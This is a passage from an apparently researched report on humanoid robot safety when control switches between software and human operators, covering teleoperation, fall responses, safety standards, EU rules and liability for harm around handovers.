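Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) cites an interview in which the head of Zeroth, another robot maker, said that teleoperation in the home would be necessary for safety. This would require operators on call instead of by appointment. If the 10,000 robots in 1X's first-year target (eWeek, *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*) each needed unscheduled help 1% of the time, an average of 100 operators would be busy at any moment, and the company would need more for busy periods.

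NEO's protection against injury comes mostly from its body and from limits on what it can do. It has a soft polymer covering, joints that can't pinch fingers, and motors that pull on tendons with little energy. Børnich has said that it can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. The soft covering helps protect people whoever is in control, including a tired operator or an owner steering the robot with a phone and headset, which 1X also allows. But it doesn't stop the robot from dropping a glass or blocking a door.

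*The Wall Street Journal* tested NEO in October 2025, in the robot's best-known demonstration. Token Runner quotes a voice telling the reporter, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Being in the same building avoided most of the delay that an operator in California would have when controlling a robot in a home across the country. Børnich said afterward that the actions labelled as AI in the company's launch video were fully autonomous, and that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026.

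In May 2026, eWeek reported that 1X had started producing robots but had not yet delivered any to customers. The company planned to deliver the first to US homes by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. It is unclear whether those deliveries have begun. 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*.

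In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) argued that 1X should make remote work its main business, with operators cleaning homes or helping in elder care from miles away. That would avoid sudden takeovers, but the robot would still need to reach a safe position on its own if its connection failed.

### Digit's kneeling response

Agility Robotics has taken almost the opposite approach with Digit 5, the latest version of its warehouse humanoid. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot continuously checks for people with its sensors and an onboard computer. When it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stops, or sits down. In the company's video, a person comes round a corner and Digit drops to its knees. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on the kind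 of human presence the robot detects.

This is robot-initiative switching to prevent harm, with kneeling as the minimum-risk condition. Unlike a standing humanoid, one in a stable kneeling position could lose power without toppling. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, a fall to the floor would also release 44% less energy.

Kneeling is the difficult part. Digit can lift 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), and kneeling quickly with a heavy box is a different problem from kneeling with empty hands. While kneeling, the robot could also hit a shelf or somebody's foot, as the G1's arm hit its surroundings in many simulated stops. The promotional video shows that Digit 5 can kneel when a person appears, but a safety case would need to include how long kneeling takes, how often it succeeds with different loads, and how many people the sensors miss.

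False alarms would also matter, because if a warehouse worker passes every minute and the robot kneels each time, managers will want it to kneel less often. Having several responses may help, since the robot can step aside for a person crossing at a distance and kneel only when someone appears close by. Each response could have its own false-alarm rate and risk of a fall, so a single overall figure would hide the differences.

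Agility's Digit has not yet worked enough hours to settle such questions. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Agility's stock-market filing, which reports that the company earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Agility had commitments from nine facilities, but only three robots at its flagship customer. The filing suggests that the fleet was still very small, although Tangermann describes the company's progress at customers such as Amazon and Toyota as considerable.

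The industry is growing fast. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Many went to theme parks, shops and other public places. Shipments are a poor measure of hours of useful work, however. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, of which only a few thousand were working.

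### Figure's factory and home results

Figure has published more about its robots' work than most makers. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the company's 11-month deployment of its Figure 02 humanoid at a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. The company's list of highlights doesn't include how often a person had to step in.

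Even if nobody had been hurt in those 1,250 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one harm in about 420 hours, at 95% confidence. That is close to the rate in the invented hospital example, where there was one harm in 364 hours when the switching system detected 80% of hard spells. The factory record would also apply mainly to one repetitive job, so it couldn't show how the same robot would behave among patients.

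A result from September 2026 comes closer to an intervention rate. Figure tested its newest model in 30 homes the robot had never seen, and Token Runner reports that it succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version without a new form of pretraining on human video. The company counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety, but the score doesn't separate these failures from others, such as leaving a shirt unfolded. The share of attempts that needed a safety intervention could therefore be anywhere from zero to 44%.

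Figure's rule is still better than counting an attempt as a success after a person has rescued the robot. Adding one number, the share of attempts that ended in a safety intervention, would make the result useful for judging how much human supervision the robot needs.

The systems described so far change the level of autonomy for different reasons:

| Change of control | Who or what starts it | Main purpose |
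|---|---|---|
| ViGIR's supervisor adjusts the level during a task | Operator | Finish the task |
| WPI-CMU's Atlas freezes before a fall | Software | Prevent a fall |
| NEO's Expert Mode | Owner, by appointment | Finish a chore and collect training data |
| Digit 5 stops or kneels near people | Software | Prevent harm |
| A person stops Figure's robot during a home trial | Person supervising | Prevent harm |

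A change in autonomy level made for one purpose can also serve another. ViGIR's operator corrected the hand to open the door, but the same pause for permission could prevent an injury. The purpose matters most when designers choose what triggers a change and how to measure success. A company that uses takeovers to finish chores will count finished chores, so it could report excellent results even if its operators were causing more collisions.

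### Who is in control in the video?

Most people know humanoids from their makers' videos, which often don't say who or what is controlling the robot. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner checked ten videos from six makers for a label describing how the robot was controlled, either in the video or on the maker's own page. Three, all from Figure, labelled the robot autonomous. One from AGIBOT had a partial label, and five had none, including all three from Boston Dynamics, whose current robot is also called Atlas. The remaining video, from 1X, had no captions to check.

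As The NESS (2025) points out, a robot in a demonstration may be autonomous, teleoperated or following a program written for the occasion. A video that doesn't state how the robot was controlled therefore doesn't show that a person was steering it. The three modes have very different implications for safety. If a teleoperated robot puts a cup down gently next to a child, the video is evidence about the operator's skill and the robot's hands. A buyer who takes it as evidence about the software may leave the robot alone with a child.

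A single label for the whole robot, such as "autonomous" or "teleoperated", can mislead because an operator may control only some of its functions, and these may change during the video. An honest caption would need to include who or what controlled the walking, the arms and the choice of task, and when that changed. Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a fall came from a bad command, a balance failure or a handover of control.

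Demonstrations are also a poor sample of the situations a robot will meet. A maker can film a task until it goes well, and the rare situations that cause injuries may never occur during filming. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that makers need to learn continuously from failures and unexpected situations, and that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in building the systems for this. iMerit has a commercial interest in the subject.

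### What an intervention log would have to contain

Applying the formula in the hospital example requires numbers that are missing, such as how often someone actually takes over in dangerous conditions and how often a handover causes harm. Counts of parts loaded, miles walked and robots shipped don't provide any of these numbers.

A useful log would record the level of autonomy for each layer of control before and after every change, who or what started the change, and why. It would also record when the new controller began to act effectively, how close people were, and what happened next. It would need to include near misses too, because injuries are so rare.

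A count of interventions is hard to interpret by itself. A falling rate could mean that the robot has improved, that it is doing easier work, or that its operators have stopped paying attention. Banik and Hovakimyan's estimate of how readily a person overrides a robot is ambiguous in the same way. Logs of alarms that operators ignored and of accidents in which nobody intervened would help distinguish these explanations.

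Even with complete logs, comparing the harm rates at each level of autonomy could be misleading. In the hospital example with perfect switching, the robot works alone in ordinary conditions and causes 0.001 harms an hour, while the operator takes over in hard conditions and causes 0.02. The operator would look 20 times as dangerous as the robot, but the robot would have caused 0.1 harms an hour in the same hard conditions, five times as many as the operator.

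A fair comparison requires similar situations. Companies could get closer to one by recording the robot's surroundings at each takeover and replaying the moment in a simulator with and without the takeover. Jiang and colleagues did something similar in their tunnel study. For a humanoid in a crowded room, the simulator would also have to predict people's movements, and the result could depend on that prediction.

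## What standards, laws and expert reviews say

Standards bodies are writing rules for humanoids without the intervention records that would show which rules work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting the first international safety standard for robots that must balance actively to stay upright, but it will not cover homes or hospital wards.

### What ISO 10218 leaves uncovered

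ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, suits arms on a fixed or stable base, not robots that may fall over when they lose power. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which reports the conclusions of an IEEE study group, notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes limits on force and pressure for robots that touch people while working with them. Nobody knows how to apply these limits to a humanoid, and they were not meant for accidental contact with passers-by.

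The study group found one robot safety standard, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, whose scope does not exclude legged machines. Its stability requirements cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base, so a robot could meet them and still fall when someone bumps into it.

Reliability is also hard to measure. For its most important safety functions, ISO 10218 typically requires a grade that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. This measure suits a circuit that cuts the power, but a humanoid can fall without any part failing, for example on a wet floor. Prather and Keller therefore argue that engineers should measure how often a behaviour succeeds.

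A rough calculation shows the gap between the two measures. If people trigger a humanoid's stop once every 100 hours and 5% of stops fail, the robot has one failed stop every 2,000 hours. To have fewer than one failed stop in a million hours, it would have to fail fewer than one stop in 10,000. In Sun and colleagues' simulations of the G1, which started stops at every stage of the task, about 35% of stops failed.

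### The draft for robots that balance

ISO's catalogue lists the new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), as a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, also lists the document as a planned European standard.

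In the meantime, makers have little to follow. When BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal, its notice stated that companies were already using such robots and that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots excludes those that balance actively.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. That could include Digit's warehouses but not the homes of NEO's customers or a hospital corridor full of visitors. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled only by an operator. It would therefore cover a humanoid that sometimes walks by itself but not one that an operator always steers, even if both use the same balance software and can fall equally hard.

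Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. Such a standard would permit switching autonomy levels without requiring it. A maker could meet it with a slow, soft robot that never hands over control, and this might be the safer design.

### Keeping people out of the way of a fall

Prather and Keller give an example of how a standard could protect people from a falling robot. The robot would have a safety zone around it with a radius equal to its own height, stretched in the direction it is moving. When someone entered the zone, the robot would put both feet on the ground and stand almost still, posed so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power. They stress that this is an illustration, not a recommended rule.

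The average humanoid in the study group's market data is 163 centimetres tall. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, the zone would reach both walls, so anyone walking past would make the robot stop, and on a busy ward it might hardly move. If people approached from both sides, the robot would have no safe direction to fall.

The group also proposes tests of standing, walking, carrying, handling objects, recovering from a fall and physical contact with people, which would produce useful figures such as the largest push a robot can withstand. None of the six tests includes a change of control. In Xin and colleagues' trials, however, robots often fell when one controller replaced another mid-motion, so a robot could pass all six and still be dangerous at a handover. To check for this, testers could repeat each test with a takeover, a lost link or an emergency stop at a random moment.

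Prather and Keller acknowledge that nobody can test every combination of task, surroundings and disturbance, and that good test results have not been shown to carry over to real work. They therefore also want standard measures of stability that a robot could calculate while it works and use to trigger a safer mode.

### Grading a robot whose level changes

The study group declined to define "humanoid", because any list of required features would leave out some robots and a loose definition would include too many. It suggested classifying all robots on several separate scales, which cover physical abilities, behaviour, and the people and places they will encounter. One behaviour scale covers emergency stops, faults and loss of power.

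| Level | What the robot does | What has to work at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything | Only the power switch |
| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb its energy of motion | Brakes |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Motors and control software |
| 3 | Looks around, then moves to a safe state | Motors, software and sensors |
| 3-1 | Does the same after losing its main power source | All of these, plus reserve power |
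| 4 | Always works in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone | Nothing new, because the precaution comes first |

Levels 2 and 3 depend on switching to a fallback controller when something goes wrong. At level 4, the robot has already chosen a pose from which it would collapse away from people, so safety does not depend on a switch. This is hard for a robot that walks through crowds, but it avoids relying on a computer that may have failed.

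Each robot would receive the highest level it can achieve, which could mislead buyers. A humanoid that reached level 3 while standing with empty hands would be rated level 3, even if it managed only level 0 when its main computer crashed. The fallback controller that Sun and colleagues tested had no information about its surroundings, so it would not reach level 3.

China is also developing grades for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from the industry ministry that includes standard methods for grading capabilities. *Standards and Regulations*, on the trade site Robot Today, states that China already has a complete national standard for certifying a humanoid's intelligence. This claim is hard to reconcile with the draft plan, which was still open for public comment in September 2026.

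Neither account mentions a grade that changes during operation. A capability grade would normally stay the same when an operator takes over, because the robot can still do everything it could do before. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the grade measures self-sufficiency, while switching changes self-directedness. A hospital would need a grade when it buys the robot and a display of the current level of autonomy while the robot is working.

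### What supervisors must be able to do

The IEEE group surveyed experts and laypeople about what they expect of humanoids, collecting 50 responses, and drew on interviews with 12 people in the United States who were not engineers. Respondents thought that a human-like appearance leads people to overestimate what a robot can do and how safe it is to stand near. They wanted robots to signal their next action and whether they have detected someone. These opinions from a small sample can suggest requirements, but they cannot show that a light or a spoken warning prevents injuries.

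In predictable surroundings, the group advises, a supervisor can mostly monitor the robot and intervene quickly when something unexpected happens. In uncertain places full of people, it recommends a hands-on supervisor who is constantly aware of the scene and can override the robot.

The first half of this advice conflicts with the research on takeovers, in which people who mostly watch lose the awareness they need to intervene quickly. A quiet service corridor may be a good place to let a robot work alone, but the quiet also makes its supervisor less likely to step in quickly when needed. It would be more realistic to require the robot to stop safely by itself and wait for the supervisor.

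The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function where relevant. A remote supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras, and must receive an alert when a dangerous situation needs their intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

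The last rule is difficult for a humanoid because, when the link drops in the corridor, the robot has to stop delivering medicines but keep balancing. A sensible reading would treat standing still or kneeling as not operating. The permitted actions are also much more limited than the remote guidance in NEO's Expert Mode. A maker that wants both would have to treat full teleoperation as a separate mode with its own safeguards.

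The regulation also covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

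The EU's AI Act uses "varying levels of autonomy" to cover systems that differ from one another in autonomy, although the phrase could be read as describing one system that switches levels. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a robot model that stops learning before the maker sells it. The regulation sets no maximum time for a handover and no minimum warning, so a maker could comply with these clauses and still give its operator two seconds' notice.

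### What the reviews found missing

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a scoping review from the University of Szeged in Hungary, shows where research has concentrated. The reviewers found 3,973 records, read 150 in full and kept 121 peer-reviewed studies published from 2021 to 2025. Fifty of these appeared in 2025, although the search ended on 8 October.

Most of the studies in the review deal with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening impacts and managing falls. Fewer cover ethics and social effects, and the fewest cover cybersecurity or standards. One fall predictor gives more than a second's warning, over twice as much as *SafeFall*, but that is still less time than an average takeover takes. None of the review's four research questions covers handing control to a person. The review's three layers of physical protection (preventing contact,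 limiting its force and handling emergencies) rely mostly on software and mechanical design.

A scoping review maps the research in a field without pooling results, so the number of papers on a method does not show how well the method works. This review also considered only peer-reviewed work in English, which leaves out accident records and manufacturers' internal tests. It does show that the humanoid safety research it covered includes little about the moment when an operator takes over.

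Reinmund and colleagues' review of variable autonomy prioritized prominent journals and conferences and frequently cited papers, so the sample covers influential work well but may miss other approaches researchers have tried. The most common applications were search and rescue, with 13 papers, and military work, with nine.

Reinmund and colleagues found three main gaps in the evidence:

- Most studies took place in simulations or specially built courses. Half of the 28 experiments were entirely virtual.
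- Participants were often convenient to recruit. Eleven experiments used students at the researchers' own universities, and five used members of the research team.
- The studies examined only the operator's role, leaving out bystanders, passengers and patients.

Researchers also interpreted the number of switches differently. Some took it as a sign of trust in the robot, others as a sign of reliance on it or of efficient teamwork. A high number could equally mean that the operator and the software kept taking control from each other, as in the Birmingham corridor.

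In response, Reinmund and colleagues propose 11 design guidelines. Seven concern the research and design process. Teams should choose a set of ethical principles, decide what the robot is for, identify everyone it affects, assess ethical risks, recruit representative participants, plan studies with the people affected, and evaluate the results with established measures and interviews. For the hospital robot, teams would involve patients, visitors and cleaners as well as operators.

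The other four guidelines concern the robot. Designers should decide who or what may start a change based on the setting, offer specific control modes for specific functions, allow some flexibility in when changes happen, and choose suitable triggers. Changes fixed in advance are easier to regulate but work poorly when something unexpected happens, while changes made on the spot can catch an operator unprepared. Reinmund and colleagues therefore favour fixing the sensitive steps and leaving the rest adjustable, as team ViGIR did with its thresholds. Designers need to choose triggers carefully because some use cameras, eye trackers or stress-sensing wristbands, which collect personal data.

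Other projects have used several of these guidelines. One team, for example, assessed the ethical risks of a disinfection robot in an Irish hospital. But nobody has compared robots designed with and without the guidelines, so there is no evidence yet that following all 11 reduces harm. The guidelines are most useful as a list of questions that performance trials tend to miss.

Operators and bystanders also need to know what the robot is doing and why its autonomy level changes. *Who's in Charge Here?* (Methnani, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) surveys how research on variable autonomy treats transparency and explainability, and finds that most of the research overlooks both or does not consider them explicitly. It warns that a poor or badly timed change of level can cause errors and conflicts over control, and can lead people to stop using the robot. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review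 of teams of people and AI, concludes that the effects of greater autonomy depend partly on how smoothly responsibility shifts and whether the person stays aware of the situation.

Methnani, Chiou and colleagues suggest asking what the team's mission is, who needs an explanation, what that person needs to know, why, and how to provide it. The answers differ between people. Before accepting control in the corridor, the operator needs to know that the robot is holding a tray and has stopped because of a crowd. A visitor needs to know whether the robot has seen them. Someone investigating an accident a month later needs a record of what both the operator and the robot knew at the time.

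### Does a takeover button give a person control?

Many AI guidelines require human oversight. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) argues that a person's presence alone does not provide it, and proposes variable autonomy as a way to secure "meaningful human control". *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains this term as meaning that people and institutions remain in control of an autonomous system and are therefore morally responsible for what it does. Robots have no legal position of their own, so a person or an organisation has to answer for them.

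In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the need to keep a tray away from a child. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. A robot with a fixed high level of autonomy may fail the first condition when it meets something its designers did not foresee. Variable autonomy helps because it lets a person who sees the problem intervene.

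The opposing worry is that the operator is officially in control but can barely influence the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Variable autonomy could make this worse, because a robot that hands over control just before an accident leaves a person officially in charge when it happens.

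Both sides agree that a person's presence is not enough, but they disagree about what else the person needs. A right to take over gives the operator authority, but control also requires time, information and skill. An operator can have all three when choosing a route for a robot that is standing securely, but has no time to act when handed a humanoid already leaning 10 centimetres off balance. The argument for meaningful control is therefore convincing for slow decisions but fails for fast ones, even on the same robot.

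### Who answers for harm around a handover

Suppose the corridor robot requests help while it is still moving. The operator accepts, and one second later the tray hits a visitor. A log that records only the level of autonomy would show that the operator was in control. But the driving studies showed that one second is rarely enough for a new controller to change what happens. The operator may have had no chance to prevent the collision.

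Reinmund and colleagues distinguish forward-looking responsibility, a duty to make sure things go well, from backward-looking responsibility, answering for what has happened. In the corridor, the maker and the hospital had most of the forward-looking responsibility, because they decided how much warning the operator would get and how many robots one person would supervise. Investigators who start with the last person to touch the controls may never examine those decisions.

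Assigning blame fairly depends on details that a good log would contain. The table below gives the most likely answer in each case as a moral judgement, and courts in different countries may decide differently.

| What the records show | Who should probably answer |
|---|---|
| The alarm came too late for anyone to act | The maker |
| The request waited because the operator was helping another robot | The hospital or operating company that set the workload |
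| The screen showed the wrong level of autonomy for the arms | The maker |
| The operator sent a safe command and the software changed it into a harmful one | The maker |
| The operator had time and a clear view but steered into the visitor | The operator, and the employer if training was poor |
| The link failed in a place known to have bad reception | The hospital, and the maker if the robot had no safe fallback |

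Comparing levels of autonomy requires a record of switches, but telling these cases apart requires more. The log must include what the operator's screen showed, when the request appeared and when the operator accepted it. It must also include the network delay and each command before and after the software altered it, and all the clocks must agree to within a fraction of a second. On a humanoid, the balance software's record also matters, because the robot may have swung its arm into the visitor to prevent a fall.

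Reinmund and colleagues are exploring an "ethical black box" for this purpose. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings, motor outputs and the robot's internal status. How it should represent changes of autonomy is still a research question. Continuous recording in a hospital or home would also capture patients and families, so access to the recordings would need strict limits. The recorder could overwrite its data every few minutes unless there is an alarm, a takeover or an impact, but this could erase evidence of an injury that nobody noticed at the time.

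The safety data that the EU's Machinery Regulation requires would help an injured visitor, but the regulation provides for it only so that makers can show national authorities that they comply. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may be more useful to the visitor. It lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that a product was defective if the company does not do so.

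The directive also does not reduce a maker's liability to a victim when another person's mistake contributed to the injury along with a defect. A maker could therefore be fully liable for a late alarm even if the operator also reacted badly. The victim still has to prove that the robot was defective, and a humanoid that fell after a hard shove may not have been.

China's industry ministry announced on 2 December 2026 that it would consult on a compulsory standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots, along with eight others, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The planned ethics standard would cover the tracing of responsibility, give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, and require the robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot.

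A code identifies the machine but not who was controlling it when someone got hurt. To show that, the code would have to be linked to a log of handovers and to each operator's identity. The reminder also doesn't tell bystanders whether a person is currently watching and steering through the robot, which they might want to know. A light on the head that changes colour when an operator takes over could show this, if the public knew what the colours meant.

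Notices to the operator can also prevent disputes over responsibility. Before a planned takeover, the screen could list the functions the operator is about to control, such as walking and the left arm, and the software could keep the robot still until the operator confirms. Responsibility for those functions would then pass to the operator at a recorded time, and the maker and the hospital would answer for what happened before it. If an emergency leaves no time to confirm, the operator should not become responsible just because the software has stopped.
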